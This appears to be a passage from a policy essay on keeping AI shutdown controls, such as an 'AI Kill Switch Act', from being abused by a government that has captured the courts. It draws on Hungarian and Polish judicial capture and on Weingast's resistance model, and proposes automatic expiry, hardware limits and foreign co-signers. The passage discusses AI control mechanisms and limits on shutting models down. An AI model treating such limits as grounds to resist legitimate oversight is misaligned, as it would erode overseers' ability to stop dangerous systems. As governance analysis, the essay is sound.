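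Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. The party changed the rules so that it could choose constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. It then lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly a tenth of them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the early retirements in November 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts, and many of the judges never got their positions back.

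Poland's Law and Justice party had no such majority when it took office in 2015. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in three constitutional judges whom the previous parliament had properly elected, and swore in the new majority's choices instead. When the constitutional court ruled against the government's changes in March 2016, the government refused to publish the judgment. By the end of that year, its appointees controlled the court.

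In both countries the process took a year or more, so a captor who has just taken office will probably face courts that are still independent. A control meant to last for decades can't rely on the courts staying that way. For instance, the rewritten emergency clause for the AI Kill Switch Act ends a shutdown after 14 days unless a federal court extends it. A captured court would extend it every time, so the clause would be safer with a maximum, perhaps 60 days, that no court could lengthen.

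To overturn a president's order, Congress usually has to pass a law, which the president can veto unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. If a power instead expires unless Congress renews it, a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. Automatic expiry would not stop a captor whose party reliably controls the legislature. Hungary's parliament, for example, repeatedly renewed the government's emergency powers after 2020.

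### Why limits on rulers hold at all

A court has no army, so its rulings depend on other people's willingness to obey them. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast 1997) explains when they will, using a model with a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can violate one group's rights but needs the support of at least one group to stay in power. If both groups resist, the ruler backs down or loses power, but if only one does, the violation succeeds and that group is worse off for having resisted.

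Suppose the ruler takes 10 units from group B and gives 3 of them to group A, and resisting costs each group 1 unit. If this happened only once, A would take the 3 units and stay quiet. But if A thinks there is a chance q that the ruler will later take 10 units from it too, staying quiet is worth 3 − 10q. Resisting is worth −1, assuming B joins in and the ruler never tries again. A should therefore resist if q is above 40%. These numbers are invented, but the logic follows Weingast's. A ruler can survive by sharing the proceeds with one group and convincing that group that it will never be a victim.

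Even people who want to resist must agree on what counts as a violation, or each will wait for the others to act. Weingast thought constitutions and pacts between elites help by setting limits that everyone can recognise. His main example is England, where Charles II and James II moved against the Whigs with Tory support. When James turned on the Tories as well, the two parties united to remove him in 1688 and wrote down the limits they would defend together.

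Anthropic's case partly fits the model. OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. These groups agree on little else. Their coalition didn't win the appeal, but it made the designation more politically damaging for the government.

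Weingast's argument helps explain why the June order, which hurt so many people at once, was hard to sustain. But a captor who suspends one newspaper's account gives nobody else a reason to resist, and can buy off the paper's competitors with early access to a new model.

Capture resistance also favours precise rules over broad standards. Anyone can see that a 14-day order still in force on day 20 has passed its limit, but people can argue for months about whether an order was "proportionate", and two courts reached different results over what makes a supplier a risk.

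### Safeguards that work without a friendly court

Automatic expiry needs the least outside help to work. When an order lapses, the company can turn its model back on, and the captor has to threaten the company openly to prevent that. As in the rewritten emergency clause, the law should forbid a second order on the same facts, in terms plain enough for the company's engineers and bankers to recognise a breach, though they may still be afraid to act on it.

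Technical limits go further, because nobody can carry out an order that the equipment doesn't allow. For example, Anthropic could not have obeyed a president's order to read what officers were asking the military's version of Claude, or to disable the copies already running. As the appeals ruling shows, this protection doesn't extend to the next version, because whoever trains it can change its behaviour. A technical limit therefore has to cover updates too, as in chip designs that reject any rule naming a particular owner. It also has to be in place before the captor takes control, because a government that controls the courts can order a company to remove it from future products.

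Signers abroad can refuse an order even when every domestic institution has given in. Poland's disputes with the EU's court are a related case and provide some evidence. In 2018 the Polish government lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which would have removed 27 of 72. About three and a half months after the change took effect, the court ordered Poland to suspend it, and Poland reinstated the judges. But Poland defied a later order about a disciplinary body for judges, even after the court imposed a fine of €1 million a day in 2021.

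A foreign signer would restrain a captor more than a foreign court would if the equipment won't act without the signature, because the captor would need the signer's cooperation before acting instead of only risking a penalty afterwards. A shutdown switch should therefore require at least one signature from outside the country. A captor may still be able to replace the equipment, leave the agreement or pressure the signer, so this safeguard mostly delays the captor.

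One objection is that technical limits also bind a legitimate government. Voters may elect leaders to deal with a danger the designers didn't foresee, and those leaders may find that the switch doesn't work against it, or that a signer in another country refuses to sign because that country's companies profit from the model. Hardware can't make an exception when the facts justify one, as a judge can. The Pentagon would add that elected officials should decide how a country defends itself, and that engineers who fix the limits in advance have made a political decision without answering to voters.

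This reply is a strong argument against limiting whether a government can stop a dangerous model. It is a weaker argument against limits on singling out one customer, acting in secret or keeping an order in force indefinitely, because an honest government rarely needs to do these things in an emergency. Such a government does sometimes need to cut off a single attacker, and a short suspension that expires automatically seems a fair compromise. Legitimate governments should also be able to change the limits, but slowly enough for an election to happen first.
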